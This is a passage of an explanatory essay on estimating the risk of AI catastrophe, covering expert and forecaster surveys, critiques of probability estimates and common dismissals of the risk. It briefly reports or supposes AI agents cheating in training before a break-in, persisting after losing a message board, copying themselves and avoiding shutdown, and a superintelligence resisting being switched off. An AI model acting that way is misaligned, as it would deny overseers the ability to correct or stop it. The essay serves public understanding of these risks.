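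In both examples, the figure for an unsound argument is roughly what you would have believed if you had never heard the argument. Refuting an argument for doom doesn't show that AI is safe, and finding a flaw in a safety case doesn't show that it is dangerous. This figure is also the hardest to defend, and changing it can change the result a lot. If you put the risk without the company's argument at 0.1% instead of 5%, its system would have about a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 0.05%. Ord and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they consider the objection that even dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world. They reply that no known mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. Advanced AI has several proposed mechanisms, each with at least some support, so anyone who sets the fallback figure close to zero has to justify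 it separately.

The correction matters much less for moderate estimates. If you thought Carlsmith's argument was 70% likely to be sound and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, his 5% would fall only to about 4%. Carlsmith had also tried to allow for such doubts. He worried that detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with already feared AI. A reader who lowers his 5% for those reasons counts them twice.

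## Using the estimates of experts and forecasters

Carlsmith's 5% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% each come from one person's judgement about a few steps. Surveys and forecasting tournaments collect judgements from many people, which cancels out some individual mistakes but not those everyone shares. The published figures run from a fraction of 1% to about half, partly because different groups answered different questions.

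### Two older estimates

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, and 89 experts on particular risks. They made forecasts and debated them from June to October, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

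The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss these results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, one version of the main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. For example, if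 nine people answer 5% and one answers 100%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14.5%.

### The current estimates

AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction-or-disempowerment question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

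Because people favour round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few researchers change their minds, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that figure. The mean rose by about two percentage points. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts samples from.

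The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

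Most of humanity might survive a catastrophe of that size, so the chance of extinction should be lower. But the question doesn't cover permanent disempowerment without mass death, and a panellist who answered 2% could think that outcome much more likely.

AI systems make the forecasts in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that includes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research gave rise to the idea of superforecasters. The economist Tim Harford reported the project's figures in the *Financial Times* in September 2026. The forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

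AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a contest to predict a wide variety of events. But *AI forecasting in 2026* says that most claims that AI matches the best human forecasters rely on questions whose answers were already known. Success over a few months is also weak evidence of skill over decades, for both AI systems and people.

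In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' 2023 question, five times each. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers surveyed in 2023 answered between 0% and 70%.

That agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on overlapping collections of text. These probably included the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The 241 models' answers are therefore closer to one estimate than to 241 independent ones. However, Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might reflect better judgement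 or only differences in training, and Kauk doesn't claim to know which.

| Who answered | When | Outcome and deadline | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 superforecasters in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% | AI as Normal Technology |
| AI experts in the tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% | AI as Normal Technology |
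| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024, published September 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI experts on the Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
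| AI forecasting systems | Reported September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Less than 5% | Harford |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10% | Kauk |

### Why the groups disagree

Experts disagree partly because they have different ideas of what AI is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its owners could always turn off, while those in the other expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

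Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better would help the debate. But people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so their concern may lead to familiarity as well as result from it. Knowing a field's terms also doesn't show that its claims are true, since astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do. Field's survey had a response rate of only 10%, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship.

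Long discussion did little to bring the two sides closer, which suggests that ignorance of each other's arguments is not the main problem. The tournament's report concluded that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics finished with an estimate of 0.12% for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the worried experts with 20%. Neither side had moved far towards the other.

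Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the strongest questions did little to reduce the disagreement. The Institute expected one of them to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

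The two sides gave much closer estimates for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon these effects could happen. The sceptics expected slower change and more time to respond, and it is hard for any single argument about AI to change such a general view of how the world works.

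Short-range forecasts offer a partial test of who understands the pace of change. In 2025 the Institute compared the tournament's near-term forecasts with what had happened. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Both groups had thought this unlikely in 2022, when the superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by then and the experts gave it 8.6%.

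Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Some specialists told the blog that these errors may be a single large mistake, because AI's abilities tend to improve together, which makes many forecasts fail at once. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical rates works badly for AI.

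Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who uses these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because research on other subjects found that experts in a field forecast worse than trained forecasters. The near-term results weaken that advice for AI. They don't show that the experts are right about catastrophe, since a forecaster who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about whether people will keep control. But the Institute's current experts give an estimate for 2100 that is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so a forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated progress should check whether she has underestimated the risk as a result.

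### How the question changes the answer

In an experiment in the tournament's report, the public's estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 depended heavily on how the question was asked. People who answered with a percentage typically said a few per cent. Others first saw the odds of various rare events and then answered in the form "one in so many". Their typical answer was below one in a million, at least 10,000 times lower.

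Someone who thinks an event very unlikely and has to give a percentage will often write 1% or 5%, because 0.0001% doesn't occur to her. Seeing examples of tiny odds may make her answer too low. The experiment suggests that many people have no settled probability in mind before someone asks, but it doesn't show which answer is better. Superforecasters have far more practice with small probabilities, which may partly explain why their estimates differ from those of AI researchers.

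Verbal answers cause a different problem, because it is unclear what probability they express. In October 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its public panel for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, the typical answer was 35%. The samples differed and YouGov set no deadline, but it is hard to believe that most of the public expects extinction while thinking a far smaller disaster unlikely. People who answered "somewhat likely" probably meant something closer to "I can imagine it" than "more likely than not".

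Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the share who gave extinction or severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the wording, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. Wording affected their dates more. In the latest round, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. That is a 56-year difference between two nearly identical events, and experts may not have considered their estimates of catastrophe any more carefully.

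Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event where the audience answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. These people had chosen to attend a talk about the danger. They also picked a range instead of writing a number, and the question asked about "unimpeded" AI advances, so the wording may have raised their answers as well.

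Newspapers often compare surveys that define catastrophe very differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries over several rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or any harm above $100 billion, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if it did enough financial damage.

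Even a forecast's publisher sometimes misreads the question. For one forecast of AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario had come true. The average answer was 23%, which the Institute at first reported as a 23% probability of the scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would fall short could still have answered 23% if she expected some colleagues to judge it differently. The Institute corrected its report after a critic pointed this out, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

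### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should give these estimates no weight. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither shows whether people can control superintelligent AI.

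Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should happen. Physicists can estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects the properties of an AI system to the chance that it will take over. Estimates built from premises, such as Carlsmith's, organise a person's guesses but still depend on them.

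The remaining way to defend a forecast is to point to the forecaster's good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence, and that even a long record would show very little about how someone handles tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point.

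If each forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, the cautious forecaster's average score is lower by something like 0.01², or one in 10,000. Luck also moves the average, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so distinguishing this difference from luck would take roughly 1/0.01⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. Someone could overstate small risks for her whole career without anyone being able to show it from her scores.

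A forecaster who gives an event no chance at all receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsure forecasters to lean towards the top of their range. Someone who finds 0.01% and 5% equally believable would maximise her expected score by reporting the average, about 2.5%. Reporting the average isn't clearly an error, because 2.5% is also the right figure for her to use if she had to place a bet.

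Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the experts and forecasters were already worried about AI before anyone asked for their estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise lists selection and framing among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The tournament's organizers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that later forecasters will stay close to the tournament's medians now that these are public.

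In the autumn of 2026 they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that estimates had become no more rigorous. They are concerned that officials may mistake a guess about extinction for the result of a tested method, which an economic or weather forecast might be. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises the Institute's panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

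Harford's more practical worry is that a number can be correct and still not help. He recalls a computer manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would buy it in mainframes, which the company made, or in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government might have an accurate p(doom) and still have no idea what to regulate. He wonders whether exchanging such figures is a way to begin a serious conversation about AI or a way to avoid one.

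Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want, and she writes that estimates of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she still makes a judgement about probability, as LeCun does when he claims that doom is less likely than a nuclear holocaust. She thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a group of nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%.

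### The replies

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that every decision contains a forecast, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion to remove the risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If it judged only by expected cost and refused, it would be acting as though the disaster had less than a 0.1% chance of happening. Leaving that estimate unstated makes it harder to challenge without making the decision more rigorous.

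Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that leaving a guess unstated does not make it better justified, and that a government could choose measures that work across a wide range of probabilities. They recommend such measures, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader reasonably asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. If uncertainty is a reason to doubt a 10% estimate, it is also a reason to be less confident that a restriction would do harm.

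They acknowledge that they look for reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger and set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate it, because they think people who want to limit others' freedom should carry the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for a government, but, like Cappelen and colleagues' demand for survival stories, it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

Another reader argued that AI risk has no baseline estimate that leaves out efforts to prevent it, because the companies creating the risk also work on control as part of making a useful product. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection would help. Some of the Institute's forecasters gave low figures because they expected early disasters to make governments act. If officials took those low figures as a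 reason to do nothing, the figures would no longer apply.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because people can track who makes accurate forecasts about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about measurable milestones, but they object to extending that trust to forecasts of extinction.

Evidence from smaller disasters might narrow that gap. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook covers losses that start at a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and Harford notes that these can be observed and might inform estimates of larger risks. The Institute's panel has made similar forecasts. The median expert gives a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. Both groups think that if it happens by then, there is an even chance it happens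 by 2035, which implies probabilities of about 31% and 35%. Superforecasters were much less worried than AI experts about extinction in 2022, but they are slightly more worried about these smaller disasters, so they aren't simply complacent about AI.

This would do for AI only part of what small impacts do for asteroids, because large and small asteroids do damage in the same way. The panel expects most AI disasters to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a hundred of those might provide little evidence about whether an AI would seize power. Forecasts of events closer to a takeover, such as agents running undetected inside a company, would be a better test.

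### Reading a spread from below 1% to about half

The highest figures usually come from individuals. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of the leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, as Hubinger had. The interviewees may know things that outsiders don't, but Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, so we can't infer from their answers what most people in the companies think.

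Some of the disagreement among the estimates comes from their different outcomes and deadlines, so 0.38% and 50% are not the two ends of a margin of error. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, the Institute's experts give 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, fairly close to the AI forecasting systems' estimates of less than 5%. The 10% medians don't contradict these lower figures because they refer to a broader outcome with no deadline.

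But much of the spread reflects real disagreement. In 2023, researchers answering the same question gave estimates from 0% to 100%, so "experts say 10%" describes the middle of a wide range of answers rather than a shared view. The seven rows in the table also aren't seven independent observations, because the language models were probably trained on the surveys and the AI forecasting systems can look up what human forecasters have published.

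Averaging doesn't settle the matter either. The sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% have an ordinary average of about 10%. If you instead multiply their odds and take the square root, you get 1.7%:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.017

The ordinary average makes sense if you think one side is right but can't tell which. The second method makes more sense if both sides have judged partly different evidence and made errors of similar size in opposite directions. Choosing a method therefore involves an assumption about the disagreement, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of six.

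These estimates are more useful for checking your own figure than for replacing it. If you multiplied probabilities and got 0.001%, you are far below the median of even the most sceptical group, and you should be able to say which step you think they got wrong. The same applies if you got 90%, which is well above the estimates of almost everyone who has answered these surveys, including most people who study the danger for a living.

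## Testing the common dismissals and recognising caricature

Many people dismiss the idea of an AI catastrophe in one sentence, such as "it's science fiction" or "someone would switch it off", without estimating how likely it is. A reply that short can be right, but only if it answers a claim that people worried about AI believe.

To tell whether an objection addresses a real view or a caricature, it helps to ask whether the people who hold the view would accept the description of it, and whether the objection still works against the view's strongest version. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding form of the first question, which he called the ideological Turing test. You pass if you can state your opponents' view so well that a judge can't tell you from one of them.

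The first question is useful mainly for beliefs, because people can reject an accurate description of their motives. An executive who denies being greedy may still be greedy. The second question is limited because the strongest version of a view may have few supporters. If most people who fear AI expect robots with red eyes, it is worth telling them why they shouldn't, as long as the critic doesn't claim to have answered Carlsmith too.

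### "It is science fiction"

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, so he doesn't underrate the technology. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" and that people believe in it mainly because of films. He can't rule it out, but he puts it in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow.

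The objection that fear of AI comes from films is a good reason not to treat public fear as evidence. If films would have frightened people whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But the objection doesn't weaken the arguments for AI risk, since anyone can check Carlsmith's premises without having seen a film. An idea's appearance in fiction is also very weak evidence of whether it will come true. H. G. Wells wrote about a time machine, which no one has built, but he also described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and the physicist Leo Szilard, who had read it, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

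Kaplan's comparison with aliens is weaker, because nobody is trying to build aliens. The newsletter Big Technology calls the 10% estimates "science fiction" for now, but it also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AI that can improve itself.

In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown relays a more technical version of this argument from an AI practitioner who writes as "Sam at apperceptive". Sam thinks the industry's leaders took their picture of AI from bad science fiction and from the methods they learned before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In one of those methods, reinforcement learning, a program can loosely be said to want whatever earns it a reward. The "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, including people, is a program of this kind. According to Sam, reinforcement learning has only ever settled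 on a stable strategy in small worlds such as video games, because a larger world requires far too much data and time.

That is a reason not to assume that the paperclip story describes present systems. But developers now also apply reinforcement learning to language models, on long programming tasks in real software. OpenAI found that such training had rewarded some of the cheating behind the July break-in at Hugging Face. The older theory may therefore fit the agents of 2026 better than the chatbots of 2023. Fiction may also do some harm. Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems learn how an AI is supposed to behave from the stories in their training data.

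### "It would have to hate us"

In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a reader quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker mocking people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". His underlying point is sound, because evolution gave primates a drive for status and solving problems well doesn't require one.

The dismissal fails the first question because believers agree with him. Clark explains in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that their argument "only requires competence aimed at a goal", and that the machine need not be conscious or enjoy power. Singal likewise notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that believers have long said malice isn't necessary.

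A stronger objection, made in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, is that believers in AI catastrophe have quietly retreated from predicting that AI will develop malign intentions to claiming that its intentions don't matter. The piece argues that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still makes sense only if machines become conscious, and that whether a machine really wants anything affects what it will do.

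The word "want" adds nothing unless it helps us predict something. We can predict that the chess program Stockfish will defend its queen without deciding whether it is conscious. Such predictions depend on the system continuing to work towards a result when something gets in its way, which people can observe. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within days of losing the first one.

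Other critics attack instrumental convergence directly. The pseudonymous blogger Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the concept is too vaguely defined to have predicted much, and that it resembles other armchair predictions, which have usually failed. Arepo also disputes its use in explaining the Hugging Face attack. Arepo's case against the concept still stands after the second question, as does Thorstad's objection that nobody has shown why an AI would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone. Sceptics can use these arguments instead of the one about hatred.

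### "Someone would switch it off"

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they wouldn't notice and turn off the computers. Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the way to deal with a tamperproof Doomsday Computer is "don't build one".

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn such remarks into an argument with explicit premises. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

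- People build it.
- They give up control of the resources it needs.
- They automate the whole economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

People can intervene at every checkpoint, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

Most worried researchers would accept that conclusion, because it is about what people can do. The Future of Life Institute tried to use the first checkpoint in 2023, when it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The argument becomes a dismissal only if one adds that people will in fact step in.

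Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could shut down a superintelligence once it existed. It could copy itself to many places, break into networks, or entangle itself with power grids so that a shutdown would hurt everyone. These fears are reasonable, but they rest largely on defining superintelligence as far better than people at planning and persuasion. Like the reply that "it would find a way", this argument is weak when the AI lacks the means to act.

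They think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, though developers would have to recognise the danger and then agree to stop. They point out that no leading laboratory joined the 2023 pause. Since then, OpenAI has twice paused training and shelved a product, which shows that a company can stop after an accident. The events of July were less reassuring on Schmidt's question about noticing, since OpenAI's staff failed to act on weeks of warning signs. By 2023 Schmidt had changed his mind and called AI an existential risk, mainly because people might misuse it.

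The off switch is a good answer to anyone who thinks today's systems could kill everybody. For future systems it is still a plan, which depends on someone building the monitoring and giving a named person the authority to use the switch.

A related reply is that the danger comes from people rather than machines. The roboticist Noel Sharkey attributed it to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, an AI catastrophe would require some human failing, such as careless design, misuse or weak regulation, and we have other reasons to correct those failings, so there is little need to study AI takeovers. They answer that if every bad decision counts as a failing, the first premise is true of any technology and gives no guidance. To know which failings matter most, somebody has to study how a takeover could happen.

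Hedges says in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* that the greatest danger comes from the men who own the technology. That may be true, but it supports the claim that humanity could fail to manage AI, because a small group that used AI to seize power permanently would have caused an existential catastrophe.

### "It distracts from present harms"

Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on the harms of current AI, calls talk of extinction a diversion, and in 2023 the journal *Nature* told people to stop discussing tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. The serious form of this complaint is that parliaments have limited time, and companies would rather discuss an imaginary machine than their biased products or their use of private data.

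Even if it were entirely true that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from present harms, that would help us decide what to discuss but would not be evidence about the size of the risk, since news of an approaching asteroid would also distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it is correct. They test four alleged effects of the talk about extinction:

- It increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation.
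- It lets executives dominate policy and ask to regulate themselves. Executives already had that influence, and in industries such as tobacco they used it to play risks down.
- It lets companies steer the debate towards the future. Companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures.
- It leads politicians to legislate for the future. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

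The paper accepts that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of its seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, so readers should check the paper's evidence as carefully as they would a company's.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran the most direct test, published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their three online experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and they registered their plans in advance so they couldn't choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people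 worry more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

If stories about extinction crowded out other worries, such large experiments should have detected it. But they measured only what people said after reading a few headlines, so they can't show what happens to a parliament's timetable or a charity's budget when extinction leads the news for a month, as it did in September 2026. Anyone who now claims that extinction distracts from other harms could test this by counting the hearings, laws and grants about bias, fraud and privacy before and after that month.

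### "It is marketing"

Philip Ball makes the best case for this suspicion in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that the industry has trained the public to be awed. In his account, its leaders cultivate a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant, and journalists assume that whoever builds a technology must understand it best. He wants critics to dispute this framing rather than the probabilities.

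This is partly right, since skill at training a model doesn't make anyone an expert on how governments or armies would respond to one. But the industry did not invent the danger. Ball himself mentions Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. Some of the people who started these companies already feared superintelligence, and the companies exist partly because of that fear.

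Big Technology argues that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic need fast growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. A company that valued such warnings as publicity would also have no reason to silence them, yet in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from reporting safety risks.

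Some warnings come from people who have left AI companies. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists Geoffrey Hinton, who quit Google in 2023; Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic several months before Coxon. They had no product to sell, so their warnings deserve more weight than an executive's. But they could still gain from speaking out. As Big Technology notes, a critic of the AI companies can find podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups.

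The charge that companies want favourable regulation is harder to answer. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would lose a thousandth of it, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would lose all of it. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow the whole industry would also suit whoever was ahead when the slowdown began. But not all of the companies' money has gone to supporters of regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, and withdrew a second donation of $25 million only this autumn, according to the notes to Shapira, *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

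One can allow for all this by ignoring every statement from an AI company. The transcripts from July still count, because outside investigators read them. So do Carlsmith's argument and the surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording and the year. Marketing may explain why executives speak up or sound so dramatic, but most of the evidence doesn't depend on what executives say.

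The economist Tyler Cowen doubts the sincerity of people who predict an AI catastrophe, asking why they don't bet on a fall in the stock market. Someone who expects sudden extinction can fairly answer that she would have no time to spend the winnings. That answer is weaker for anyone who expects years of visible decline first.

### "It is a secular religion"

In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Pinker complains that people who fear AI overlap with the effective altruists, who have moved from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers", and share their bad habits of thought. He writes that they start with a couple of assumptions and keep adding dubious ones. The Hinternet compares Yudkowsky and Soares to Kant's *Schwärmer*, people who work themselves into a frenzy and see spirits.

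The movement warning of AI catastrophe does resemble a religion. It offers an apocalypse and the possibility of paradise, it has founding texts, and it supplies many of its members with friends and work. Such a group could keep believing in a danger that didn't exist, so its members' confidence is weak evidence. But people can also form a sect around a true belief. Engineers who expect AI to abolish disease and death hope for a paradise too, and that doesn't tell us whether they will succeed.

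A more useful test of the charge of religion is how the group treats its dissenters. Arepo's attack on instrumental convergence appeared on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, and Ryan Greenblatt and Nate Soares disagree in public about how likely extinction is after an AI takeover. But Arepo complains that people there still rely heavily on the concept without saying so. The coming years will provide a better test. If powerful AI arrives, behaves well and stays under control, and believers respond only by postponing their predicted catastrophe, the charge will look much stronger. It would still not apply to the many surveyed researchers who have never belonged to the movement.

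### Pinker and Alexander

An argument in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily intelligent people caricature each other. On 20 September, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. He said Pinker had called people like Alexander paranoid and preposterous for long enough.

Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined six days later, saying that debates with an audience vote reward clever insults. He still called most of the "doomer scenarios" preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser", but said he had attacked ideas, not people. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of the letter, he also admitted that he had underestimated language models and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly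 controlled AI agents seriously, and recommends careful engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

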